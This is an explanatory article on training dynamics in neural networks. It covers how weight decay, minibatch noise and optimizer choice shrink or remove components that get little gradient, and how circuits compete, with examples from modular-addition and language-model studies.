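# Competition inside neural networks and the loss of trained behaviours

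## What keeps a part of a network in place

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest working part is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (very often one that turns negative sums into zero). Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words of a text to the position where the network is predicting the next one. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates attention heads with layers of units. Here, "component" means any part of a network that can be singled out, whether a weight, a unit, a head, a direction in the activations (the numbers that pass between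 layers) or a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and a training step moves every weight slightly against the gradient. Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Both stages produce trained behaviours, which are regularities in the outputs such as recalling a fact or refusing a request.

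All the components share one loss, and no separate mechanism preserves a circuit that used to be useful. The arithmetic of a single training step is a safer starting point than evolution for understanding what happens to a component, or to the behaviour it produces, when the training data no longer require it. In evolution, unused organs wither and better variants take over, but a network in training is one object and its parts do not reproduce.

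### Three forces in one update

In its basic form the step is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (gradient + decay coefficient × old weight)

or, in symbols, w′ = w − η(g + λw). The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far each step goes. The coefficient λ sets the strength of weight decay, a pull on every weight towards zero at each step, whatever the data are. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take the idea from work of 1988 by Hanson and Pratt, and prove that for this simple rule it makes no difference whether one shrinks the weights directly or adds a penalty on their squares to the loss.

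Rearranging gives w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight with zero gradient decays by one ten-thousandth of its value per step, so about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 100,000.

The gradient g in the formula is only an estimate. Going through the whole training set at every step would cost too much, so the usual procedure draws a small random sample, a minibatch, and computes the gradient on that. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) writes the minibatch gradient as a deterministic part plus a random one, and the split leaves three forces in the update:

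- The average gradient, which the full training set would give, pushes persistently towards lower loss.
- Decay pulls towards zero.
- Minibatch noise pushes at random. Random pushes mostly cancel, so noise moves a weight far only over many steps.

Smaller minibatches make the noise stronger, and using the full training set at every step removes it, as *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) points out.

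Leaving noise aside, a weight can rest at a nonzero value only where the average gradient equals −λw, so that training on the data pushes the weight away from zero exactly as hard as decay pulls it back. The gradient for a useful component can still be close to zero, because a network that performs a task well makes few errors on it. If decay or noise weakens the behaviour, errors return and the gradient strengthens the behaviour again. This corrective part of the gradient is the restoring gradient, and it exists only while the training data exercise the behaviour.

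Few large networks train with plain SGD. Adam, introduced in *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), remains among the most commonly used optimizers, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025). It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which cancels the size of the gradient. If every gradient a weight receives becomes a thousand times smaller, the steps stay practically the same, at most about one learning rate long. The steps shrink when gradients keep changing sign, because those gradients average out to little. A small but steady gradient can therefore hold a weight in place under Adam when it might not under SGD, though much depends on whether weight decay is applied before the division (coupled) or after it (decoupled). Newer methods such as Muon compete with Adam, and *The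 Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) finds that the best choice for pretraining language models changes with the minibatch size.

### Two meanings of "little gradient signal"

The phrase covers two situations that have little in common. In one, the training data barely updates a component's weights. In the other, it updates them often, but only for other purposes, and no training example exercises the old behaviour.

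The clearest examples of idle weights are those for rare words. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in an input table with one row of weights per token. If a token never occurs in the training text, the gradient on its row is exactly zero at every step, and only weight decay changes the row. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, looked for such rows in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model whose training corpus is public. They found 251 rows that had shrunk almost to zero. Of these, 250 had a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.11 to 0.60 for tokens that occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the corpus. None of the 251 tokens occurred in that sample.

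The same token also has a row in a separate output table, which the network uses to score candidates for the next word. Every prediction spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, so the output rows receive a gradient at every step even if their token never appears. Across a wider sample of such tokens from many models, most output rows had not collapsed. An unused token can therefore have weights that are still being trained, so one has to check which of its weights are unused. The collapsed input rows are also poor evidence about forgetting, because they never supported a trained behaviour. Rare tokens that do occur are closer to the case of a trained behaviour being lost. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay disproportionately harms the model's performance on them, while the average loss barely changes.

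A model can lose a behaviour when its weights keep changing and the new data contain no examples of that behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French passages and then fine-tuned it on English only. The rate at which it produced French fell steeply in fewer than 100 steps. Fine-tuning still produced plenty of gradient, and some of it worked directly against French, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one and training that raises the English ones lowers the rest. French had no restoring gradient, because the new data contained no examples on which the model's errors in French would increase the loss.

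Decay alone explains what happened to the unseen token, and one can compute the outcome in advance from the learning rate and the decay coefficient. The result for the bilingual model depends on how much English and French share, how the new updates affect the shared weights (the damage they cause is called interference), and how long training continues.

### A task with a known solution

A component is much easier to follow through training when researchers know what it computes, so many experiments use modular addition. The network is given two whole numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime for p and present each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input contains no information about the number's size or digits. He,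 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call it a canonical problem for studying how networks learn.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out in detail how a small transformer solves the task for p = 113. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 units. Its solution places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so that a higher k takes the numbers round the circle more times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a full turn brings one back to the start, just as division by p discards multiples of p. The network scores each candidate answer c by

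cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right remainder.

A single circle would separate the candidates poorly, because for p = 113 the best wrong answer scores about 0.998 whatever the frequency. But which wrong answers come close depends on the frequency k, so when the network adds the scores from several circles, they reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They trained it on the full training set at every step, so there was no minibatch noise and only the average gradient and weight decay changed the weights.

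The task is also a standard setting for grokking, or delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training set early but succeeds on unseen cases only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues coined the term in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known example, modular division, the network got nearly all its training cases right within 1,000 steps but took close to 1,000,000 to do as well on unseen cases.

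### What can happen to a component, and how to tell

A component or behaviour that loses its support can meet several fates, and a test of the outputs alone will confuse some of them.

| Outcome | What happens | What measurement should find |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | The component's weights move towards zero | Weight norm falls; removing the component matters less and less |
| Reuse | The weights stay in service for another function | Norm holds up; removing the component now damages a different behaviour |
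| Suppression | The behaviour leaves the outputs while its internal representations remain | Probes still find the representations; relearning is fast |
| Erasure | The representations themselves are lost | Probes fail; the network must learn the behaviour again |
| No change | The component goes on as before | Removing it does the same damage as it always did |

The outcomes can overlap or follow one another. Shrinking carried far enough ends in erasure, and so may reuse.

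Weight norm, the overall size of a set of weights, takes the least compute of these measurements but is easy to misread. Many networks rescale their activations between layers, so a component's weights can shrink considerably without it losing influence.

Ablation is a more direct test, in which the experimenter removes a component, or sets its contribution to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. When Nanda and colleagues ablated any one of the five frequencies, the loss rose markedly, while ablating any other frequency did no harm. They also removed everything the units contributed along the ten directions that carry the five frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each), and the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers. Results like these show that the network relies on a component. Ablation is less informative about a behaviour that has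 already disappeared from the outputs, because there is no performance left to measure a drop in.

Probes can help here by testing what the activations still encode, often with a simple classifier that tries to read some fact off them. Luo and colleagues compared the activations for coherent French sentences with those for the same sentences in shuffled order, reasoning that a network that no longer distinguishes the two has lost its knowledge of French. The activations remained distinct until about step 100, well after the model had mostly stopped writing French. A probe can also pick up information that the network no longer uses, so a positive result needs other supporting evidence. Luo and colleagues obtained it by putting French back into the training data. The model recovered the language at once when they did this before the internal change began, but its ability to relearn dropped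 sharply afterwards. By both measures, the early loss of French was suppression.

Speed of relearning needs a baseline, preferably the time an untrained network takes to learn the same behaviour. Without one, fast relearning may only mean that the behaviour is easy to learn.

### Choosing among whole networks

A behaviour can also disappear through outer selection, a process outside the network in which developers choose which trained versions to keep. They usually save copies (checkpoints) during training and keep the best, try many settings, or release one variant and drop the others. This is so common that papers mention it in passing. Kingma and Ba, for instance, searched a dense grid of learning rates and other settings for each optimizer and reported the results at the best one.

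Suppose a company fine-tunes twenty copies of a model and releases the one that refuses the fewest requests. The released model refuses less often than the average copy, but the company's choice could explain the whole difference, even if no part of any of the twenty networks displaced another part.

The toy experiments also have this problem. In a smaller network without attention heads, He and colleagues found that several frequencies compete within each unit during a single run, and that the random starting weights largely determine which one wins. Anyone who picks among runs with different starting weights is therefore also picking which frequencies win. Power and colleagues tuned their settings on modular addition and one other task, and found that the network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten. How often grokking appears in published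 work therefore partly reflects how researchers choose their settings, but the order of events within a run does not, unless the run was picked for showing that order.

For this reason, evidence of competition inside a network has to come from measurements at successive points in one training run, or from comparisons between models chosen by the same rule. Nanda and colleagues took the first approach, following one network through 40,000 passes over its training data. They also plotted accuracy and loss for five random starts to check that the result did not depend on a lucky one. Studies that compare only finished models, such as a base model and its released successor, cannot separate competition inside the network from the choice among candidate models unless they also disclose how many candidates there were and how one was chosen.

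## Shrinkage of weights that receive little gradient

If a weight receives no gradient from the data, weight decay shrinks it unopposed. The rate depends mainly on whether the decay is added to the gradient before the optimizer rescales it (coupled) or applied to the weight separately (decoupled). AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as its typical decay coefficient in language-model training.

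### Decoupled decay removes a fixed fraction per step

With decoupled decay, zero gradient and a constant learning rate, a weight that started at w₀ has become w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps, which for small ηλ is very nearly

w₀ · exp(−ηλt)

An idle weight therefore has a half-life of ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 69,000 steps, so a pretraining run of a million steps shrinks the weight to almost nothing. Fine-tuning is shorter and usually has a lower learning rate. At η = 0.00001, a run of 1,000 steps removes about 0.1% of the weight. If the learning rate varies, the decay exponent is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so phases with a low rate add little.

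Decoupled weight decay is too slow to explain rapid forgetting. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model lost most of its French output in fewer than 100 steps, but even at η = 0.001, decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only 1% in that time. Decay is more likely to erode unused representations over very long runs.

Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, encountered this shrinkage by accident while adapting an open model to eight Indian languages. They wanted to train only the table rows for 32,000 new tokens, so they set the gradients of all the old rows to zero. The old rows still changed by about 4% in 8,000 steps, which implies an ηλ of roughly five millionths. The team traced the change to AdamW's weight decay and stopped it by saving the old rows before each step and restoring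 them afterwards.

The model's English scores had fallen to near-random levels, but decay may not be the main reason. The scores recovered only partly when Benki and colleagues trained the new rows on Indian-language text alone, and fully in a later run with 10% English text. They describe these runs as a debugging sequence, so the results don't separate the effect of the decay from that of the missing English.

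### Tokens that almost never occur in training

Developers often build a model's vocabulary from different text from what they train the model on. Some tokens then hardly ever occur in training, and a few of them cause strange outputs when a user types them. Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a systematic way to find such rarely trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*, which is named after one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp". For models with separate input and output tables, they ranked tokens by how short their input rows were. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the length of a row closely tracked how often its token occurred, for common tokens as well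 as rare ones.

A short row has two possible explanations. Decay may have shrunk it, or it may have started short and never grown. Land and Bartolo had models that differed on this point:

- OLMo v1 used no weight decay, and the rows of its untrained tokens were not near zero.
- OLMo v1.7 decayed its input table, and the rows of its untrained tokens were near zero.
- The GPT-NeoX and Pythia models decayed only the weights that a given step used, and their untrained rows were short but not near zero.

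Initial values can therefore explain why a row has a small norm, but the collapse to nearly zero appears only in models where weight decay acts on unused rows. These models also differ in other ways, and Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic test in recent language models that varied only the decay.

Liu and colleagues added up ηλ over OLMoE-1B-7B's whole training schedule and got 26 to 27. An exponent of −26.3 would shrink a row to about 4 × 10⁻¹² of its starting length, close to the measured lengths of about 3 × 10⁻¹² for the model's near-zero rows. Tripling the peak learning rate triples the exponent and, by their calculation, would shrink such rows to about 10⁻³⁵.

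They then surveyed 291 open model repositories for input rows shorter than 10⁻⁶ belonging to tokens that ordinary text can produce. Of the 190 models with separate input and output tables, 67 had such rows. None of the 101 models that use one table for both had any, because the output side sends a gradient to every row at every step.

Output gradients can even leave a neglected token with an unusually long row. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that in GPT-2, an older model that uses one table for both input and output, many of the tokens with long output rows are rare, including known problem tokens. Those rows still serve to give their tokens very low scores whenever the network predicts the next word.

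The input rows of rare tokens get a gradient on only a few steps but decay on every step. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* reports harm to rare tokens when the weight decay coefficient λ rose from 0.1 to 1.0 in models trained on film reviews.

A collapsed input row can grow again once its token appears. Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which has such rows, on Telugu text. With standard settings, the rows produced gradients so extreme that the safeguard against oversized updates overflowed and discarded the whole model's gradients on about 20% of steps. When the researchers applied the safeguard to the input table separately, all of the roughly 31 near-zero rows whose tokens appeared in training started growing the first time those tokens appeared. Their lengths rose from at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a median of 0.010.

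### Coupled decay under Adam

Coupled decay can be hundreds of times faster than decoupled decay. When the gradient is zero, only λw enters Adam's two running averages, and its size cancels when Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second. The weight therefore moves towards zero by nearly one learning rate per step, whatever the value of λ. At η = 0.0001, a weight of 0.02 reaches zero in about 200 steps. Decoupled decay with λ = 0.1 would shrink it by 0.2% in the same number of steps.

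Two hundred steps is the minimum. The average of squares covers a longer history, so it still includes values from when the weight was larger and any gradients the weight received before it became idle. Both make the steps smaller.

More often a weight keeps receiving gradients that average out to zero. If their typical size σ is much larger than λw, they cancel in Adam's average of the gradients but dominate its average of the squared gradients. The step is then about −ηλw/σ, so the weight shrinks exponentially at the rate ηλ/σ. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.001, the half-life is about 69,000 steps if σ is 0.01, but only about 690 if σ is 0.0001. Coupled decay therefore acts most strongly on the weights with the smallest gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter designed AdamW so that every weight decays at the same rate, whatever the size of its gradients.

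Under coupled decay, the average gradient has to be as large as λw to keep a weight from shrinking. Under AdamW, a tiny but steady gradient is enough, as long as it stays well above ε, a constant (often 10⁻⁸) that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### A survival threshold for units

A unit has weights on both sides, and decay acts on both. Take a unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and suppose that it affects the output only through the product ab. That holds for a linear unit, and for a unit that zeroes negative sums as long as its sum is positive. Decay on the two weights is equivalent, under plain gradient descent, to adding a penalty of

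(λ/2)(a² + b²)

to the loss. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. The penalty is therefore at least λ|ab|, and it is exactly that when the two weights have the same size.

Let G be the rate at which the loss falls as ab moves away from zero in whichever direction helps, measured at ab = 0. If the loss is convex in ab, each further step helps no more than the one before, so the loss falls by at most G|ab|. The penalty on the unit's weights is at least λ|ab|. The best value of ab is therefore zero unless G exceeds λ, in which case a small nonzero value can reduce the loss by more than the penalty it adds.

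The same rule applies when a and b are near zero. If positive values of ab help, then a changes at the rate Gb − λa and b at the rate Ga − λb. Adding the two rates shows that a + b grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate G − λ. With λ = 0.1, a unit with G = 0.12 grows and a unit with G = 0.08 shrinks toward zero.

A single weight has no such cut-off. Its penalty, λw²/2, is flat at zero, so even a very weak gradient keeps it at some nonzero value. The cut-off for a unit comes from the product of a and b. The gradient on each is proportional to the other, so a unit receives less gradient as it shrinks.

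G also depends on the rest of the network. If another unit already does the same work, there is less loss left to remove, so G falls. One unit's progress can therefore push another below the threshold, even though no part of the update compares the two.

The argument can fail where the loss is not convex, because a unit that helps only above a certain size can persist once it is large, even if G at zero is below λ. The threshold also does not apply to AdamW, because its weight decay is not equivalent to a penalty on the loss.

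A similar effect occurs in attention heads, where whole matrices multiply each other. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) reports that decay significantly lowers the rank of these products, the number of independent directions they use. This happened in both vision and language models, including in training that never repeats an example. The lower rank could harm language models, and setting the decay separately for attention layers sometimes helped.

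### Which units a network stops using

The most detailed experiments on this are by Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each on addition modulo 31. The training set was 60% of the 961 possible sums, and every training step used the whole set. The optimizer was Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 and coupled weight decay of 0.001.

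To see how evenly a layer spreads its work, they measured the length aⱼ of each unit's outgoing weights and computed the participation ratio

(Σaⱼ)² / (n Σaⱼ²)

where n is the number of units. The ratio is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 1/n if only one unit has any outgoing weight. Multiplied by n, it gives an effective number of units.

Standard training gave a participation of 0.60 in the first hidden layer, or about 154 effective units out of 256. About 84 units were nearly unused, meaning that their outgoing weight vectors were less than a tenth of the layer's average length. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient on each unit's incoming weights to the same size without changing its direction. The number of effective units rose to about 254, and no unit was nearly unused. Both kinds of network computed sums with the same circular representation of numbers, and accuracy on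 unseen sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The units fell out of use mainly after the network had fitted its training set and before it generalised to unseen sums. In five standard runs, participation was at least 0.997 when the network first fitted the training set, by epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Participation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time accuracy on unseen sums reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed by at most 0.05 after that. This timing fits the decay account, since the gradients are smaller once the network makes few training errors, while the decay coefficient stays the same. Decay also favours circuits that produce the same output with smaller weights, so the loss of units and the change of solution happen together.

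Small outgoing weights cause a unit to receive a small gradient, so a correlation between small gradients and small units would prove little about whether small gradients make units shrink. Sager and colleagues therefore assigned gradient sizes to units at random. When each unit kept its assigned share for the whole run, the final participation closely matched the imposed participation. When they instead took the uneven gradient sizes of standard training and reshuffled them among the units at every step, participation ended at 0.992, so a unit falls out of use only if its gradient stays small for a long time.

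They also tested whether the gradient's absolute size matters, or only its size relative to the decay. Dividing each unit's decay by the factor that would have equalized its gradient, with the gradient itself left alone, spread the work just as widely. Multiplying gradient and decay by the same factor changed little. They found the same pattern for two other terms that oppose the gradient:

| Term that opposes the gradient | Network | Standard training | Gradients equalized | Opposing term rescaled instead | Both rescaled together |
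|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled decay | Two hidden layers, Adam | 0.606 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.574 |
| Adam's ε | Transformer, AdamW | 0.609 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.818 |
| Decay of a per-unit gain | Two hidden layers with layer normalization, Adam | 0.366 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.343 |

The numbers are participation ratios, averaged over five random starts. In the transformer, which had 4,096 units, gradients became so small after about 20,000 epochs that ε dominated the denominator. The size of the gradient then no longer cancelled out of the update, and AdamW's decay could overcome the weaker gradients. The match is looser here, because rescaling both terms together removed only about half of the effect. This mechanism also depended on decaying the parameters of the normalization layers, which most current training code does not do.

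The gain in the last row is a trainable number that multiplies a unit's signal. Decay pulls the gain towards zero along with the weights, so a unit's signal can shrink even if its incoming weights receive a substantial gradient.

Optimizers that even out the updates do not necessarily prevent disuse. Lion gives every unit an update of the same size, but participation was only 0.535 because Lion rescales the gradient and the coupled decay together. Work also remained concentrated with Muon and five other optimizers, where participation was between 0.470 and 0.613.

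When Sager and colleagues began equalizing the gradients in networks that had already learned to generalize, nearly unused units came back into use. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 98%. The reverse change was much slower. After 30,000 epochs of standard training, participation in a network that began evenly spread had fallen to 0.67 and was still declining.

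Training on a new task can also make use of the unused units. When Sager and colleagues fine-tuned the addition networks on subtraction, those from standard training took 640 epochs to reach 90% accuracy, the evenly spread ones took 1,540, and a new network took 1,410. In separate runs, they first deleted the nearly unused units from the standard networks, which left accuracy on addition unchanged. These networks then took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 652 without the deletion and 1,480 for the evenly spread networks. The unused units therefore accounted for about two thirds of the standard networks' advantage over the evenly spread ones. They did not help with multiplication, which does not share addition's representation of the numbers. Every pretrained network learned multiplication more slowly than a new one.

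These are small networks on an artificial task, but Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on simple stories. Adam with coupled decay left 24% of the units in its non-attention layers nearly unused. Balancing each unit's decay against its gradient cut that to 1.3%, with a slightly lower loss on held-out text. AdamW left 0.9% and had the lowest loss of the three. Since AdamW is the usual choice for language models, coupled decay is unlikely to be leaving many of their units nearly unused.

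### When weight size misleads

The length of a unit's outgoing weights is an imperfect measure of what the unit does, because if a unit zeroes negative sums, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Sager and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with two other measures. Participation rose from 0.34 to 0.81 when they weighted each unit by its average activity, and from 0.42 to 0.80 when they removed units one at a time and recorded the effect on the score of the correct answer. The networks differed on both measures at least about as much as they had on outgoing weights.

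Evenly sized weights can also be a misleading guide to how many units a network needs. Sager and colleagues removed units one by one from an addition network trained with AdamW, taking the least harmful first, and found that 77 of its 256 units were enough for 95% accuracy. Its participation was 0.93, which suggests that nearly every unit mattered. The network trained with coupled decay needed 70 units.

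Normalization layers can fully cancel a change of scale. Batch normalization rescales each unit's summed input to a standard spread across the training examples, so halving all of the unit's incoming weights barely changes its output. When Sager and colleagues added batch normalization without trainable gains, participation was 0.996 and no other intervention was needed. With gains that were subject to decay, it was 0.81. Layer normalization rescales all the units of a layer together, so it cannot correct for one unit shrinking relative to its neighbours. Its gains made the problem worse, leaving 164 of 256 units nearly unused.

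This shrinkage requires weight decay. Sager and colleagues also measured the length of the part of a network's weights that lay in directions with no effect on its training outputs, where the data supply no gradient. It started at 29.9. With coupled decay of 0.001, it fell to 14.3 after 300 epochs and 7.6 after 750. Without decay, it rose to 36.0 and then 37.3, and none of the five networks trained that way generalized within 15,000 epochs.

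## How a fast-learning part takes the error signal from slower ones

Once one part of a network produces the right answer on some examples, those examples generate little error, so a second part that could have learned the same answer gets little gradient from them.

### Two paths to the same output

A small model shows how far this effect can go. Two paths lead from an input to one output, each through two weights of equal size. The strength c of a path is the product of its weights, and its gain g is the amount that each unit of strength adds to the output. With a target of s, the remaining error is

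e = s − g₁c₁ − g₂c₂

If the loss is e²/2 and all the weights decay with coefficient λ, gradient descent in very small steps changes path i at the rate

dcᵢ/dt = 2cᵢ(gᵢe − λ)

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. A path grows only while gᵢe is greater than λ, which is the survival threshold for units with gᵢe in place of G.

Without decay, both paths grow until the error is zero and then stop. Suppose s = 1, the gains are 1 and 0.8, and both paths start at a strength of 0.001. The faster path ends at about 0.83 and the slower one at about 0.22, so a 25% advantage in gain produces a nearly fourfold advantage in strength. The slower path stays at that strength because neither path receives any gradient once the error is zero.

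With decay, the slower path disappears. If λ = 0.01, the faster path comes to rest where e = λ/g₁ = 0.01. At that error g₂e is only 0.008, which is less than λ, so the slower path shrinks at the rate

2λ(1 − g₂/g₁) = 0.004

per unit of time. Its half-life is about 173 time units, or 173,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The slower path is not useless, since on its own it would bring the error down to 0.0125. It shrinks because the faster path holds the error slightly below the level that the slower one needs.

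Two paths with equal gains never eliminate each other, because the ratio c₁/c₂ changes at a relative rate of 2(g₁ − g₂)e. A path that starts a hundred times stronger stays exactly a hundred times stronger, with or without decay. Elimination requires some asymmetry besides the head start, but in deeper paths the head start itself creates one. If each path has three equal weights, its relative growth rate is 3(gᵢe·cᵢ^(1/3) − λ). This rate is higher for the stronger of two otherwise identical paths, and decay then removes the weaker one.

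The half-life above applies only to plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, a small but steady gradient could keep the slower path alive.

### Circles that survive and circles that vanish

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, an early study, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined such competition directly in networks trained on modular addition. Their main network added numbers modulo p = 59. It had an input table with 128 trainable weights per number, followed by two hidden layers of 100 units. This p has 29 possible frequencies, each corresponding to one circular arrangement of the numbers, and a random table contains a little of each. Ding and colleagues tracked each frequency's signal, the squared size of its part of the table. Typically only three to five frequencies survived, while the signals of the others fell almost to zero.

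Frequencies with a stronger initial signal were more likely to survive. The researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten random tables, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. They then changed the initial signal of one frequency and left the rest of the table alone. The frequency nearly always survived if they raised its signal far above the average and rarely did if they lowered it far below, so the initial signal has a causal effect.

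Early growth mattered too. A classifier that used a frequency's initial signal and initial gradient (the change in signal over the first few steps, including decay) predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency dies is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the sample contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

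The circles also complement each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from the trained network, it could no longer add. The loss was still considerable with two circles and close to zero with three. Each circle fails to separate the right answer from a different set of wrong ones, so the first circle to form leaves some error that others can reduce. The two-path model omits this, because its second path can only duplicate the first. Two circles can be enough, however, since a network whose starting table contained only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. Networks that started with two random frequencies had difficulty and ended with at least three.

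Some frequencies recovered from near zero. In one experiment, the network started with a single frequency in its table and finished with four circles. A path in the two-path model cannot recover like this, because each of its weights gets its gradient through the other and both are near zero. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the frequencies were missing only from the table. The hidden layers still had random weights that could respond to them, so those layers could pass a gradient back to the table.

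Weight decay caused much of the elimination. The network used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.5. These settings halve an idle weight every 139 steps, about 500 times as fast as the more usual 0.0001 and 0.1. The gradient on the table peaked at around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000, when decay became the main influence. Without decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. The number of surviving circles fell as Ding and colleagues raised the decay and rose with the width of the table.

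The team borrowed its vocabulary from ecology and first tried to describe the signals with Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each population's growth depends on products of population sizes. These overfitted the data. A simpler linear equation fitted the first 1,000 steps well. In that fit, some pairs of circles appeared to compete and others to help each other. A Lotka–Volterra-type equation does arise in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026), a mathematical analysis of network training. In that analysis, the total strength of two components stays nearly fixed, so the favoured one grows at the other's expense and the ratio between them changes exponentially. The nearly fixed total has the same effect as decay in the two-path model.

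He and colleagues later studied how frequencies compete inside individual units, in a network with 512 units and p = 23. A frequency is more likely to take over a unit if it starts large and if its phases (the offsets of its waves) in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights already match well. When the starting weights are small, the frequencies at first grow independently at different speeds, and none yet takes error from another. In runs with weight decay, the decay later removes the losing frequencies from each unit. But all 11 possible frequencies remained in the network as a whole, because different units settled on different ones. The near-total elimination that Ding and colleagues observed probably depends on their narrow network, its shared input table and the heavy decay.

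These results resemble the lottery ticket hypothesis (Frankle and Carbin, 2019), which holds that a large, randomly initialized network already contains small subnetworks that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. Researchers usually identify these "winning tickets" only after training, by deleting the smallest weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether winning tickets can be predicted from the starting weights. The study examined induction heads, which are circuits of two attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can form three such circuits, and it was hard to predict which would win. Two of the three shared a component and cooperated.

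### Gradient starvation and the neural race

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In the simplest case, one useful feature appears in every training example and a second appears in only some. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one already reduces the error on the examples that contain both.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them, using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and changing the optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary.

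Their theory defines starvation by the end of training: feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the network's final response to j. They prove that this happens under three main assumptions:

- The network is so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights.
- It sorts examples into two classes, with the standard cross-entropy loss and a penalty on weight size.
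- Two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that they overlap in the training examples.

A "feature" here is a direction in the network's response to the data and need not correspond to a single component. The theorem also compares only final states, so it does not show that a response grows and then shrinks. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy that fits the shared-error account. They replaced the penalty on the weights with one on the size of the outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. The network then learned the curved boundary.

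Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed competition between pathways in networks that are linear except for switches that turn units and connections on or off for each example. The theory takes the switch settings as given and assumes squared error, small starting weights and data whose correlations separate into independent one-dimensional problems. In the main task, a network must connect several input domains to several output domains. It could build a separate pathway for each pair or route all the pairs through one shared hidden layer. The shared layer receives gradient from every pair, so it learns faster, like a path with higher gain in the two-path model, and comes to produce most of the output.

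With ten domains on each side, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and it could then handle pairs it had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed images from the standard datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the starting weights were large, networks still learned the trained pairs but did not form a shared representation. The theory's equations include no weight decay, so nothing in them shrinks a losing pathway back to zero.

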